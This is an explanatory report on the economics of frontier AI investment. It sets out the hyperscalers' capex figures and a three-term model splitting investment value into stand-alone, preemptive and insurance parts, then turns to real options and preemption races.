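# Defensive investment in frontier AI: how far fear of rivals drives spending, and what that means for slowing the race

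## Who pays for frontier AI, and what is in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year building these models, partly because they expect AI to earn more than it costs. They may also spend because a company that holds back could lose customers, or most of its business, to a rival that does not. This second kind of spending is defensive investment. Nobody has settled how much of the total is defensive, and that share affects whether the companies could agree to slow down.

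### What the money buys

Most of the money goes into data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, and the specialised chips those computers run on. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, cites a rule of thumb that the building accounts for about a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and the equipment inside for the rest. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' quarterly reports, quotes a slightly different split from Alphabet, Google's parent company: about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went into servers and networking equipment, and 35% into data centres. Alphabet expects the servers to last about six years and the data centres seven to forty. Roughly two thirds of the outlay therefore has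 to pay for itself within about six years.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets. It is the best public measure of the build-out because companies have to report it, but it leaves out a good deal. It excludes running costs such as researchers' salaries, electricity and rented computing. Many training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, use rented computing, so capex excludes their cost too.

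### The companies that build

The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Meta usually counts as another, although it has built mostly for its own use. Oracle, the fifth, is smaller but growing faster. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the five companies' capex from company filings and, for 2026, from forecasts available by June. The last column below gives the companies' more recent guidance (their own public forecasts), which Fitzgerald recorded in October for the first four and Holloway (2026), in *Oracle Q1 Results*, reported in September for Oracle.

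| $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | Latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 810–835 |

Spending was flat until 2023. It then grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the June forecasts implied a further 98% in 2026. The newest total is a rough sum because Oracle's figure covers a fiscal year that ends in May 2027. It is roughly consistent with the estimate in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, that five technology giants would spend up to $828 billion in 2026. Part of Oracle's jump may also be due to accounting. According to 龙, in *甲骨文电话会*,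 a Chinese account of Oracle's September call with analysts, the company expects its net cash outlay to stay at or below $70 billion, and some of its customers pay in advance or supply their own chips.

Not all of this money is for AI. The $155 billion spent in 2022 also covered offices, ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. But even if none of that sum was for AI, and the companies had spent the same amount again every year, about $600 billion of the June forecast for 2026 would still be unexplained. The totals also leave out some companies. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller firms that own data centres and rent out computing spent another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025.

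The five companies' capex was equivalent to 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and rises to 2.4% in the June forecast for 2026. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the five companies also build outside the US.

Amazon told investors that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. No company has issued a formal figure for that year, but Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's spending from its contracts, leases and plans, for a total of $1.09 trillion across the five. Fitzgerald thinks that the four companies other than Oracle are likely to reach $1 trillion together.

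Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this with money from their older businesses, but that is becoming harder. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow (cash left from operations after capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capex that quarter equalled 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. AI-related companies are also borrowing from lenders outside the banking system. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds' loans to these companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026),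 the bank's annual survey of the world economy, lists the sustainability of AI investment among the main risks, alongside persistent inflation and weak public finances.

### AI labs and governments

The second group of spenders consists of AI labs, companies whose main business is building models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known. They own fewer data centres than the hyperscalers and rent much of their computing. OpenAI, for example, trained its model GPT-6 Astra at an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas. Both labs have also made large advance commitments to Amazon for computing on Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI chips: Wachter and Wachter list two gigawatts for OpenAI and five for Anthropic. (Engineers measure very large data centres by the electrical power they draw.)

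The same machines can thus appear in two sets of accounts, as capex for the company that buys them and as a computing bill for the lab that rents them, so adding the two together would count them twice. The hyperscalers also take on some of the labs' risk, because whether their investment pays off depends in part on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising enough money to honour multi-year contracts. *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界, pointed out this dependence in July.

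Governments, the third group, buy AI systems for their own use and subsidise the industries that supply the field. Aldasoro and colleagues trace the first part of the rise in US AI-related investment after 2022 to new semiconductor factories. Companies built these partly because of the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises domestic chip production, and partly to depend less on foreign suppliers. A government can consider such a factory worth having even if it never earns a normal return.

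### Two accounts of the spending

The usual test of whether an investment is worth making is its net present value (NPV): the expected future gains, discounted to today, minus the cost, measured against a stated alternative. Suppose that a data centre costs $10 billion today, that its owner expects it to bring in $11.55 billion a year from now, and that investors require a return of 10% a year. Then

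NPV = $11.55 billion ÷ 1.10 − $10 billion = $0.5 billion.

The result is positive, so the company builds. Most of the dispute is about the "stated alternative", which is easy to overlook. The $11.55 billion is money the company would not have if it did not build. It may come from new customers, or equally from existing customers who would otherwise have left for a rival with better AI. The arithmetic and the reported capex are the same in both cases.

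One explanation of the boom is that companies spend because they expect to profit. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies maximise value and that the last dollar each invests just breaks even (an NPV of zero), then work backwards from the spending to the growth in AI that would justify it. There is good evidence of demand. According to 龙's account of the Oracle call, 97.9% of the company's AI chips are in use. When rental contracts on older chips ran out that quarter, Oracle renewed or resold all of them at prices 20% higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. With demand like this, a company could want more data centres even if it had no serious competitor.

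On the other account, many of the companies would spend much less if they did not fear that a rival would succeed. On this view, much of what a company gains by investing is avoiding a loss that it faces only because others are investing too. If every company built half as much, each might keep about the same share of the market and save a great deal of money. One can accept this account without thinking that AI is worthless or that executives are irrational.

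Several facts seem at first to favour this second account. The spending is very large compared with how much big companies now use AI. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) scored the annual filings of about 500 of the largest US companies and found that in 2025 only 11% had built AI deeply into their business, while a further 10% used it in production. Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter operating profit fell from 40% of revenue to 20% in a year. Investors have begun to object, yet the companies plan to spend more. Fears about the scale of the capex helped take $1 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, at the end of October.

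This evidence doesn't settle whether the spending is defensive, because a profitable project with a long life also drains cash in its first years, and companies often build ahead of demand. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that legal settlements as well as AI spending cut into that quarter's profit, so Meta's margin is a poor guide. It would help to know how much Amazon would spend in 2027 if it knew that Microsoft and Alphabet were going back to their 2024 budgets. If its spending is defensive, it would spend a good deal less; otherwise it would spend about as much as it now plans, or even more, since customers would have fewer places to go. Nobody can observe that figure, so the evidence has to come from less direct sources, such as changes in total investment, the reasons executives give, and the record of earlier races.

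### Why the answer matters for slowing down

Some people want to slow frontier AI, usually because they think safety research and law need time to catch up. Their chances depend a good deal on why companies are spending the money. If fear of rivals drives most of the spending, a limit that bound every company equally would remove much of the reason to spend, and the companies might even welcome it. The hard part would be assuring each company that the others were complying. If the companies mainly expect to profit, the same limit would cost them money they were counting on, and they would have reason to resist it even if they were sure everyone else would obey. A government would then have to impose the limit or change what the companies stand to earn.

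On either account, it matters that the spending is highly concentrated and slow to reverse. Yu and colleagues found that fewer than half a dozen companies account for the very large technology capex in their sample, so an agreement would need few signatories. A company that decided to cut back would still be paying for existing commitments for years. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had promised $924 billion in future purchases and had a further $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

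Motives may also differ between kinds of spender. Hyperscalers have an existing business to protect. Alphabet made $26.2 billion in profit in a single quarter, much of it from search advertising, and a rival's AI system that answered people's questions directly could reduce that profit. The exposure varies even among hyperscalers. Amazon rents computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it stands to gain whichever of the two does better, whereas Meta has had no comparable cloud business.

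Most labs, by contrast, have no older line of business for AI to destroy. They mainly stand to lose their place in the race, along with the investors and staff who joined because of it. A lab may still fear its rivals intensely, but its spending is hard to describe as defending existing profits.

A government worried about a foreign lead in AI, or about its supply of chips, may keep funding AI for security reasons even when no commercial case remains. An agreement that fully reassured the hyperscalers could therefore still fail.

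## What makes an investment defensive

An investment is defensive to the extent that its value comes from limiting what a company would lose if a rival succeeded first. Executives can make defensive investments without feeling afraid, and fear can lead them to approve a data centre that would have paid for itself even without a rival. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to compare what the company would be worth with and without the investment.

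### Three ways a race can end

Take a company that is deciding whether to build a large data centre and train a new model there. "Success" means being first with a model good enough to take over some large market, such as software development. The race can end in three ways, and the company's value, discounted to today and before the cost of the data centre, differs in each:

- W if the company succeeds first;
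- S if nobody succeeds, so that its existing business carries on;
- L if a rival succeeds first.

Investing does three things for the company. It raises the company's chance of success from zero to p. It cuts the rival's chance from q to q′, because the company will sometimes succeed first. And if the company loses, it raises the company's value from L to L′, because a company with a good model can keep some of the customers it would otherwise have lost to the winner.

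If the company does not invest, its expected value is qL + (1 − q)S. If it does, its expected value is pW + q′L′ + (1 − p − q′)S. The difference between the two is

p(W − S) + q(S − L) − q′(S − L′).

The loss S − L′ equals S − L minus the part that the investment saves, L′ − L. Putting that in and collecting terms gives

value of investing = p(W − S) + (q − q′)(S − L) + q′(L′ − L).

The stand-alone return, p(W − S), is what the company expects to gain compared with a world in which nobody succeeds. The preemptive value, (q − q′)(S − L), is the reduction in the rival's chance of success multiplied by the loss that success would cause the company. The insurance value, q′(L′ − L), is the chance that the rival succeeds anyway multiplied by how much less the company then loses because it invested. The defensive value is the sum of the preemptive and insurance values. The net present value is the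 stand-alone return plus the defensive value, minus the cost of the investment.

The formula gives the data centre no value if nobody succeeds, which understates its worth because the company could still rent it out for ordinary computing. If the investment raises S to S′, the value of investing grows by (1 − p − q′)(S′ − S). This amount belongs with the stand-alone return, since the company earns it when nobody wins the race.

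### A worked example

The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars. The data centre costs 50.

| Outcome | Company's value | Chance if it does not invest | Chance if it invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company succeeds first | W = 200 | 0 | p = 0.4 |
| Nobody succeeds | S = 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rival succeeds first | L = 20, or L′ = 60 if the company has invested | q = 0.5 | q′ = 0.3 |
| Expected value, before the cost | | 60 | 128 |

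Investing is worth 128 − 60 = 68. Of this, the stand-alone return accounts for 0.4 × 100 = 40, the preemptive value for 0.2 × 80 = 16 and the insurance value for 0.3 × 40 = 12. The last two are defensive and add up to 28, or 41% of the total. Investing costs 50, which leaves a net gain of 18, so the company builds.

The division of the 28 into 16 and 12 depends on which effect is counted first, though the total does not. The calculation above counts prevention first, so each rival success that the company prevents saves the full loss of 80, and the insurance applies only to the successes that remain. It would be equally valid to count the insurance first. The insurance would then cover the rival's whole original chance of success and be worth 0.5 × 40 = 20. Preventing a rival's success would save only the 40 that insurance had not already saved, so the preemptive value would be 0.2 × 40 =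 8.

In larger models, too, the share of a race attributed to one cause can depend on the order in which the causes are removed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI labs that race for two reasons: each wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its own speed adds. Gan then estimated how much of the extra risk from racing, compared with a common limit on research, came from the contest for the prize. In the main calibration, which is illustrative, the contest accounts for over 90% of the extra risk if Gan removes it first, but for 65% on average over the two possible orders. Any such percentage should therefore be reported with the order used, unless the effects of the causes simply add up.

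### Preemption and insurance

Patent economics offers a simple example of preemptive value. In *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, Moresi and Schwartz (2023) compare two monopolists that could each add a new product. The first is secure because nobody else can develop the product, so it gains only the increase in its own profit, W − S. The second expects a new competitor to take the invention if it does not. Without the invention, its profit would fall from the monopoly level to that of a company sharing the market, so it gains W − L. Moresi and Schwartz call the difference, S − L, an added "defensive" incentive. The formula above gives the same answer when the rival is certain to succeed if the company holds back (q = 1) and the company is certain to succeed if it invests (p = 1, q′ = 0). There is no insurance value in this case, because a company that invests never loses.

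Research can serve as insurance when a company can't count on stopping a rival. *Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (Gans and Stern, 2000) studies an established company facing a newcomer that may invent something better and then license it to the established company. When patents and similar rights are weak, the established company does its own research partly to strengthen its bargaining position with a newcomer that has succeeded. This research can benefit the company even if it never produces the winning invention.

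Preemptive value, unlike insurance value, exists only if the rival's chance of success goes down, so it gives the rival a reason to respond by spending more. Suppose the rival does, and this restores its chance to 0.5 while the company's own chance stays at 0.4. The preemptive value disappears, but the insurance value rises from 12 to 20 because the company is now more likely to need the insurance. The investment is still worth 60, and the company still builds. A company may therefore keep spending after it stops believing it can hold the rival back.

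Preemptive value can be negative. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, showed that a company that loses a race may benefit from the winner's discovery if it can license or copy the result. Suppose a rival's success would raise the company's value from 100 to 110, perhaps by increasing demand to rent its computers. Cutting the rival's chance of success by 0.2 then lowers the company's expected value by 2. Some models of races exclude this possibility by assumption. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), for example, varies how much a rival's progress reduces a company's profits but assumes that it always does. Whether this holds for AI is an empirical question that depends on how quickly others can copy a leading model. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and there is no contest for the prize.

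### Share and pivotality

Defensive value is pivotal when the company would not invest without it. It is pivotal in the example because the stand-alone return of 40 does not cover the cost of 50. Its 41% share of the total does not determine whether it is pivotal. If the same data centre cost 30, the share would be the same, but the company would build even without the defensive value. If it cost 75, the company would not build even with it. Defensive value is pivotal here only for costs between 40 and 68.

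A very small defensive share can also be pivotal. An investment that costs 50 and has a stand-alone return of 48 and a defensive value of 4 is worth making only because of the defensive value, although that is only 8% of the total. It is useful to know both the share of an investment's value that is defensive and whether the investment would still be worth making without it.

Large companies usually have several possible investments to decide on. Suppose one has enough electricity for three more data centres, each costing 50 and bringing 15 of defensive value, with stand-alone returns of 80, 60 and 40. The company builds all three. Without the defensive value it would build only the first two, so its spending would fall by a third. A second company has three sites with the same cost and defensive value, but stand-alone returns of 46, 44 and 42. It also builds all three, but would build none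 without the defensive value. Defensive value makes up 20% of total returns for the first company and about 25% for the second, so an outsider who knew only those shares would badly misjudge how differently the two would react to losing it.

The difference between them is how quickly the stand-alone return falls as the company spends more. A company that can adjust its budget dollar by dollar keeps spending until the last dollar breaks even. If any of that dollar's value is defensive, the defensive value is pivotal for that dollar, even if little of the whole budget depends on it. The claim that some AI spending is pivotally defensive is therefore quite modest. Showing that most of it is would require evidence about which projects companies would still choose if they had nothing to defend.

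### If the rival disappears

A company whose defensive value is pivotal would not necessarily stop spending if its rival went away. In the original example, removing the rival sets both q and q′ to zero. With nothing to preempt or insure against, only the stand-alone return remains. If p stays at 0.4, investing is worth 40, less than the cost, and the company does not build, but it would build if p rose enough.

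But removing the rival may raise p above 0.4. In the original race, the rival still won 30% of the time when the company invested, and in some of those cases the company would have succeeded a little later without the rival. If that is true of two thirds of the rival's wins, removing the rival raises p from 0.4 to 0.6. Investing is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, and the company builds after all. It breaks even at p = 0.5, which it reaches if it would have succeeded in just one third of the cases the rival won.

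The test for pivotality removes the investment's defensive value but keeps the company's chance of winning fixed. Removing the rival also removes the defensive value, but it raises the company's chance of winning, because the company gains some of the rival's chance. The two tests can therefore give opposite answers about whether the company would still build the same data centre.

Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, found that adding rivals can raise or lower total research spending. They simulated a race among identical companies to find a cheaper way of making a product, and varied the number of companies from one to a hundred. When research is unproductive or the companies discount the future heavily, total spending is highest with a single company and falls as others join. When research is productive, spending rises and then falls as companies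 join if the cost saving is small, and rises throughout if it is large. Losers stay in business in this model, which may understate the consequences of losing in frontier AI, but the results still refute any general rule that fewer rivals means less spending.

A rival's disappearance can also change how fast a company builds. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asks how fast the owner of the world's only AI company would build if it knew that AI would be as transformational as the internet. It answers that the owner would wait for some revenue, see how new cooling systems performed and choose good sites for power plants before committing to several years of construction. This owner would still build because it expects AI to be enormously valuable, but competition would make it build sooner.

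### Hedging or expected returns?

A company can invest in AI both to hedge against its rivals and to earn a return, though people sometimes treat these as alternatives. When the alternative is not investing, net present value already counts an avoided loss as a gain. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) uses the same baseline to define the incentive to innovate. The company's current earnings matter only to the extent that they would continue if it did not invest.

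The example shows how much the baseline can matter. If nobody is about to succeed, the company is worth 100. Once the race is on, it is worth 60 without the data centre and 128 − 50 = 78 with it, so the investment gains it 18. An investor who instead compares 78 with 100 will see a loss of 22 and may conclude that management wasted the money, but the race caused that loss.

Defence may therefore be important even when evidence shows that AI investments have a positive net present value, and executives who fear their rivals do not necessarily expect to lose money.

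The baseline changes again if the question is what society gains. *Distributional Competition* (2026) compares what winning is worth to a company and to society in a winner-take-all patent race. Each company values the whole prize, whereas a planner who cared about everyone would value only how much sooner the discovery came than it would have from a rival. If a company finishes a month before its rival would have, it may gain a market worth billions, while the public gains one month's use of the invention. This gap applies to the stand-alone return as much as to the defensive value, so an investment with no defensive motive can still mostly move profit from one company to another.

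### Profit incentive and competitive threat

Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) drew a similar distinction in *Strategic R&D Policy*. They argued that the outcome of a technological race depends on two forces, which they called the profit incentive and the competitive threat. Delbono and Lambertini define the profit incentive as the winner's profit minus the company's current profit, and the competitive threat as the winner's profit minus the loser's.

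In the notation used here, the profit incentive corresponds to W − S and the competitive threat to W − L. The two overlap, because

W − L = (W − S) + (S − L).

In the worked example, the profit incentive is 100 and the competitive threat is 180. Only 80 of that 180 is the loss the company would suffer relative to carrying on as before. The other 100 is the profit incentive, so treating the whole competitive threat as the defensive part of the motive would count the profit incentive twice.

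The mistake is largest for a company with no existing business. Suppose that a new lab will be worth 200 if it wins and nothing otherwise, whether a rival succeeds or nobody does. Its competitive threat is 200, as large as its profit incentive, because a rival's win would deprive it of the prize. Yet S − L is zero, so it has no preemptive value in the sense used here. (An established company usually has more to lose, although that alone doesn't settle which of the two will spend more.)

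The older distinction adds something that the three-term formula leaves out, namely how the pace of rivals changes a company's effort. In Delbono and Lambertini's version of the race, each company has a success rate, its chance per year of making the discovery given that nobody has made it yet. When a company decides how much to spend, it gives the profit incentive a weight of one and the competitive threat a weight equal to

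(rivals' combined success rate) ÷ (discount rate).

With a discount rate of 10% a year and rivals whose combined success rate is 30% a year, the competitive threat gets three times the weight of the profit incentive. If the rivals' rate falls to 1%, the threat gets a tenth of the profit incentive's weight. With no rivals, only the profit incentive remains. A company with an enormous amount to lose could therefore still give little weight to competition if it thought its rivals were many years from success.

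### Motives that look similar

Companies sometimes follow their rivals' spending for reasons other than limiting their own losses. A useful test is whether a company would still want to spend if a rival's success could no longer hurt it, so that L and L′ both equal S. Defensive value would then be zero, but spending driven by herding, managers' interests or ordinary competition could continue.

**A financial hedge** is a contract that pays out when something bad happens. Like a defensive investment, it fails the test above, because nobody needs protection from a harmless rival. Suppose the company pays 20 today for a contract that pays 40 if the rival succeeds, which has a probability of 0.5. The expected payout equals the price, so the contract makes the company's value steadier without raising it on average. The data centre, by contrast, changes how likely the company is to win or how well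 its business survives a defeat. Shareholders can also hedge for themselves by owning both companies. A minority stake in a rival lab is harder to classify. It is a hedge if it brings only dividends and a higher share price. But if it also gives the company the right to offer the lab's models to its own customers, that right has insurance value, because the company keeps business it would otherwise have lost.

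**Herding** means copying others because their choices look like evidence. Suppose one company builds a data centre on a hopeful guess. A second company has slightly discouraging results of its own, but thinks the first must know something and builds too. A third sees two companies building and takes this as strong evidence, although it all rests on one guess. None of them needs to fear the others. Herding changes what a company believes about W or p, whereas defence responds to what the company would really lose. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) includes investor sentiment and the habit of projecting recent gains into the future among the possible sources of an AI bubble. But the paper is mainly about the prices of shares and other assets, and a company whose shares are overpriced can still plan its data centres carefully.

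The same news can prompt both herding and defensive investment, which makes them hard to tell apart. If a company learns that a competitor has doubled its order of chips, it may reasonably conclude both that AI is more promising than it had thought and that the competitor is more likely to win. Knowing why the competitor placed the order helps separate the two motives. If the competitor only wanted to collect an expiring tax credit, the order is not evidence that AI is promising, so a herding company has no reason to follow. A defensive company still has a reason to respond, because the competitor will have the extra chips anyway.

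**Career risk** is the motive when an investment protects the manager and not the company. If a data centre costs 50 and is worth 45 to the company, including its defensive value, shareholders lose 5 by building it. The chief executive may approve it anyway, expecting to share the blame with everyone else if AI disappoints, but to be dismissed for standing aside if a rival succeeds. The three-term formula still describes the decision, except that W, S and L now measure what happens to the chief executive. If all the other companies cut back, nobody could accuse the executive of missing the boom, so this spending would probably fall, just as defensive spending would. A fall in spending after a rival retreats is therefore poor evidence of whether the spending was defensive or motivated by career risk.

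An investment is harder to classify when a company makes it to keep its best researchers, who would leave for a rival if the company seemed to be giving up. Keeping them has insurance value to shareholders, because losing them would leave the company weaker after a rival's success. But the investment may also protect the chief executive's job, and saving that job has no insurance value unless a replacement would be worse. The company's published reasons would probably mention only the researchers, and those reasons might be true.

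**Empire-building** is spending by managers who enjoy running something large. They would want to spend even without a rival, as long as the company had money and the board allowed it. A half-empty data centre could be the result of empire-building, or of a company building more than it needs to discourage competitors. Sequoia Capital suggests that only companies able to absorb large write-offs can now afford the AI infrastructure race, and that overbuilding may therefore be rational. The spare capacity has preemptive value only if it leads a rival to give up or scale back when it otherwise would not have. Deciding between the two explanations therefore requires evidence about the rival's plans as well as the unused capacity.

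**Ordinary competition for customers** is the easiest of these to confuse with defence, since nearly every business invests partly to keep its customers. A cloud company may buy newer chips because a customer has threatened to leave. Without the chips, the customer would leave even if nobody ever had a breakthrough in AI. The revenue the company keeps therefore belongs in S′ − S, the extra value the investment has when nobody wins the race, and is part of the stand-alone return.

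Whether an investment is defensive depends on what counts as a breakthrough by a rival. In the market for coding assistants, for example, companies may release better models every few months, and each release may take some customers from the others. An analyst who counts every release as a breakthrough will classify much of the spending as defensive, while one who treats steady improvement as normal business and counts only a model that takes most of the market will classify much less of it that way. Two people can therefore agree on every figure in a company's accounts and still report different defensive shares because they define a breakthrough differently.

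## When a rival makes waiting costly

In the examples so far, a company could either build a data centre or not build it. Usually it can also build later, when it knows more about demand, costs and the technology. Economists call the right to invest later, without any obligation to do so, a real option. It resembles a financial call option, which lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, or decline to buy if the share is worth less. A company uses up its real option when it builds, and can lose it while waiting if a rival builds first.

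### Why waiting has value

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the idea with a factory that makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. Building it costs $800, which the company can never recover. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, the factory's expected output is worth $1,100, so building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Building now passes the usual test of a positive net present value, but waiting is worth more because the company avoids paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550.

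Waiting also costs the company money, in this example the first year's sale of $100. If the factory cost less than $642, that lost sale would outweigh the value of the information, and the company should build at once. The option to wait has value only because the company can postpone the investment but can't undo it. A company that had to choose between now and never should follow the ordinary rule and build whenever the net present value is positive.

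In most real projects the uncertainty doesn't disappear after a year. Suppose instead that the project's value, V, drifts up and down all the time. Under the standard rule, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the company should invest once V reaches a trigger

V\* = C × β ÷ (β − 1).

C is the cost, which the company cannot recover. V is the present value of everything the project would bring in if the company invested today. The number β is always greater than one, so the trigger is always above the cost. It is the positive solution of

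½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0,

where σ is the volatility of V (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), α is its expected growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. The discount rate has to exceed the growth rate, or the company would wait forever. Greater volatility lowers β and so raises the trigger.

With a discount rate of 4%, no expected growth and volatility of 20%, β is 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With volatility of 30%, it should wait until the project is worth about 2.8 times its cost. Pindyck considers both levels of volatility conservative for many projects.

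Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the trigger as a trade-off between a larger gain and an earlier one. Take a project that costs 100 and is worth exactly 100 today. If the company waits until the project is worth 150, it gains 50, but the expected delay cuts the present value of that gain to 22. Waiting for 200 brings a gain of 100, worth 25 today. Waiting for 300 brings a gain of 200, but the longer expected delay cuts its present value to 22. The best trigger is therefore 200, which matches the formula.

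The formula already allows for competition in a crude way. If the company expects the project's value to shrink by 4% a year while it waits, the trigger for investing falls from 2 to about 1.4 times the cost. Pindyck mentions competitors entering and expanding as one possible reason for such a loss. Forgoing the project's revenue while waiting has the same effect, so a company may have good reason to build quickly even without rivals.

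### Adding a rival

Suppose a company can spend 100 on a project that will bring in either 160 or 20 next year, with equal odds. Investing now is worth ½ × 160 + ½ × 20 − 100 = −10. Waiting is worth ½ × (160 − 100) = 30, because the company learns the outcome first and spends the money only if the project will bring in 160.

Now add a rival that may move during the year. If the company waits, the rival forestalls it with probability r. The company then loses the option, along with 30 of profit from its existing business. Waiting is worth

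30(1 − r) − 30r = 30 − 60r.

Investing now is still worth −10, so it becomes the better choice once r exceeds two thirds. The calculation ignores discounting and assumes that moving first always keeps the rival out and that the rival is as likely to move in a good market as in a bad one.

| | No rival (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait, then decide | 30 | 0 | −18 |
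| Never invest | 0 | −15 | −24 |

When r is between one third and two thirds, investing now beats never investing, but waiting beats both. A company can therefore have a sound defensive reason to enter a market but no good reason to enter it this year.

This result depends on the threat to existing profit. If the rival could take only the option, waiting would be worth 30(1 − r), which is never negative, so the company would never choose to invest and lose 10. A rival can reduce the value of waiting to zero, but the company invests in a project that would lose money by itself only if waiting also puts its existing profit at risk. That potential loss is S − L in the three-term formula.

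Relaxing the assumptions mostly makes waiting more attractive. With a discount rate of 10%, the company should invest now only if r exceeds five sixths. If the rival would still have a 20% chance of taking the 30 after the company moves first, investing now is worth −16 and the critical value of r is about 0.77. If that chance is two thirds or more, the company should wait however likely the rival is to move.

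A deeper problem is that r is assumed. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a synthesis of the research on such problems, points out that treating a rival's entry as a fixed chance gives the company a reason to hurry but doesn't explain the rival's decision. The rival can also invest or wait, and it is judging how likely the company is to move.

### Racing to be first

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) works out both decisions together, and *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) explains the model clearly. Two identical companies each choose when to adopt a new technology, and the cost of adopting it falls over time. The first to adopt takes business from its rival until the rival adopts too. Either company can adopt on any day and immediately sees whether the other has adopted. The invented values below show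 four possible dates for the first adoption.

| First adoption at the end of | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 3 | 33 | 22 |
| Year 4 | 40 | 24 |

Each company would most like to lead in year 4. But if one plans to do that, the other can move a day earlier and take nearly all of the 40, leaving the first with about 24. The first company can foresee this and move a day before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date at which leading is worth more than following, so the planned date keeps moving back. It stops at year 2, because before then each company would rather let the other go first.

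Neither company can safely wait, so they move earlier and earlier until leading is worth no more than following. Economists call this rent equalisation. Each company ends up with 20, for a total of 40, although the total would have been 64 if one had led in year 4. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, which Hoppe also describes, the leader keeps its advantage because the companies must commit to their dates in advance and cannot react to each other.

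Hoppe reports some evidence of such behaviour from David Genesove's study of US daily newspapers in the 1960s. Genesove found that in towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new offset printing presses. The model is a less reliable guide to frontier AI, which has more than two serious competitors. Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalisation does not generally hold with three or more companies. They also found that two companies may both adopt late, at the same time, if there is little to gain from going first.

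### When both rivals wait

The adoption model has no uncertainty about what the technology is worth, so its companies learn nothing by waiting. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) adds this uncertainty. In its model, two companies can each pay a fixed sum to start a research project, which then has a constant chance per year of making the discovery. The first to succeed wins a patent and the other gets nothing. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably, which gives both companies a reason to wait.

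When one company starts, the other's project becomes less valuable because the leader may win, so the second company has a reason to delay. It also has a reason to hurry, because the leader could now win any day and end its option to invest. If the second company reacts quickly, the leader gains only a short head start and has begun an expensive race before the prize was worth the expense. Each company may expect this and prefer not to start. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack because anyone who sprints early will bring the others along.

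Numerical examples in Weeds (2002), *Real Options and Game Theory*, show that the value of waiting depends heavily on the circumstances. Each project costs 100 and would just break even if started today, so the values below come entirely from being able to wait.

| | Value with a single owner | Value with two rivals | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility 25%, discovery rate 10% a year | 40 | 12 | One moves early |
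| Discovery rate 20% | 40 | 5 | One moves early |
| Discovery rate 50% | 40 | 1 | One moves early |
| Volatility 35%, discovery rate 10% | 51 | 47 | Both wait |

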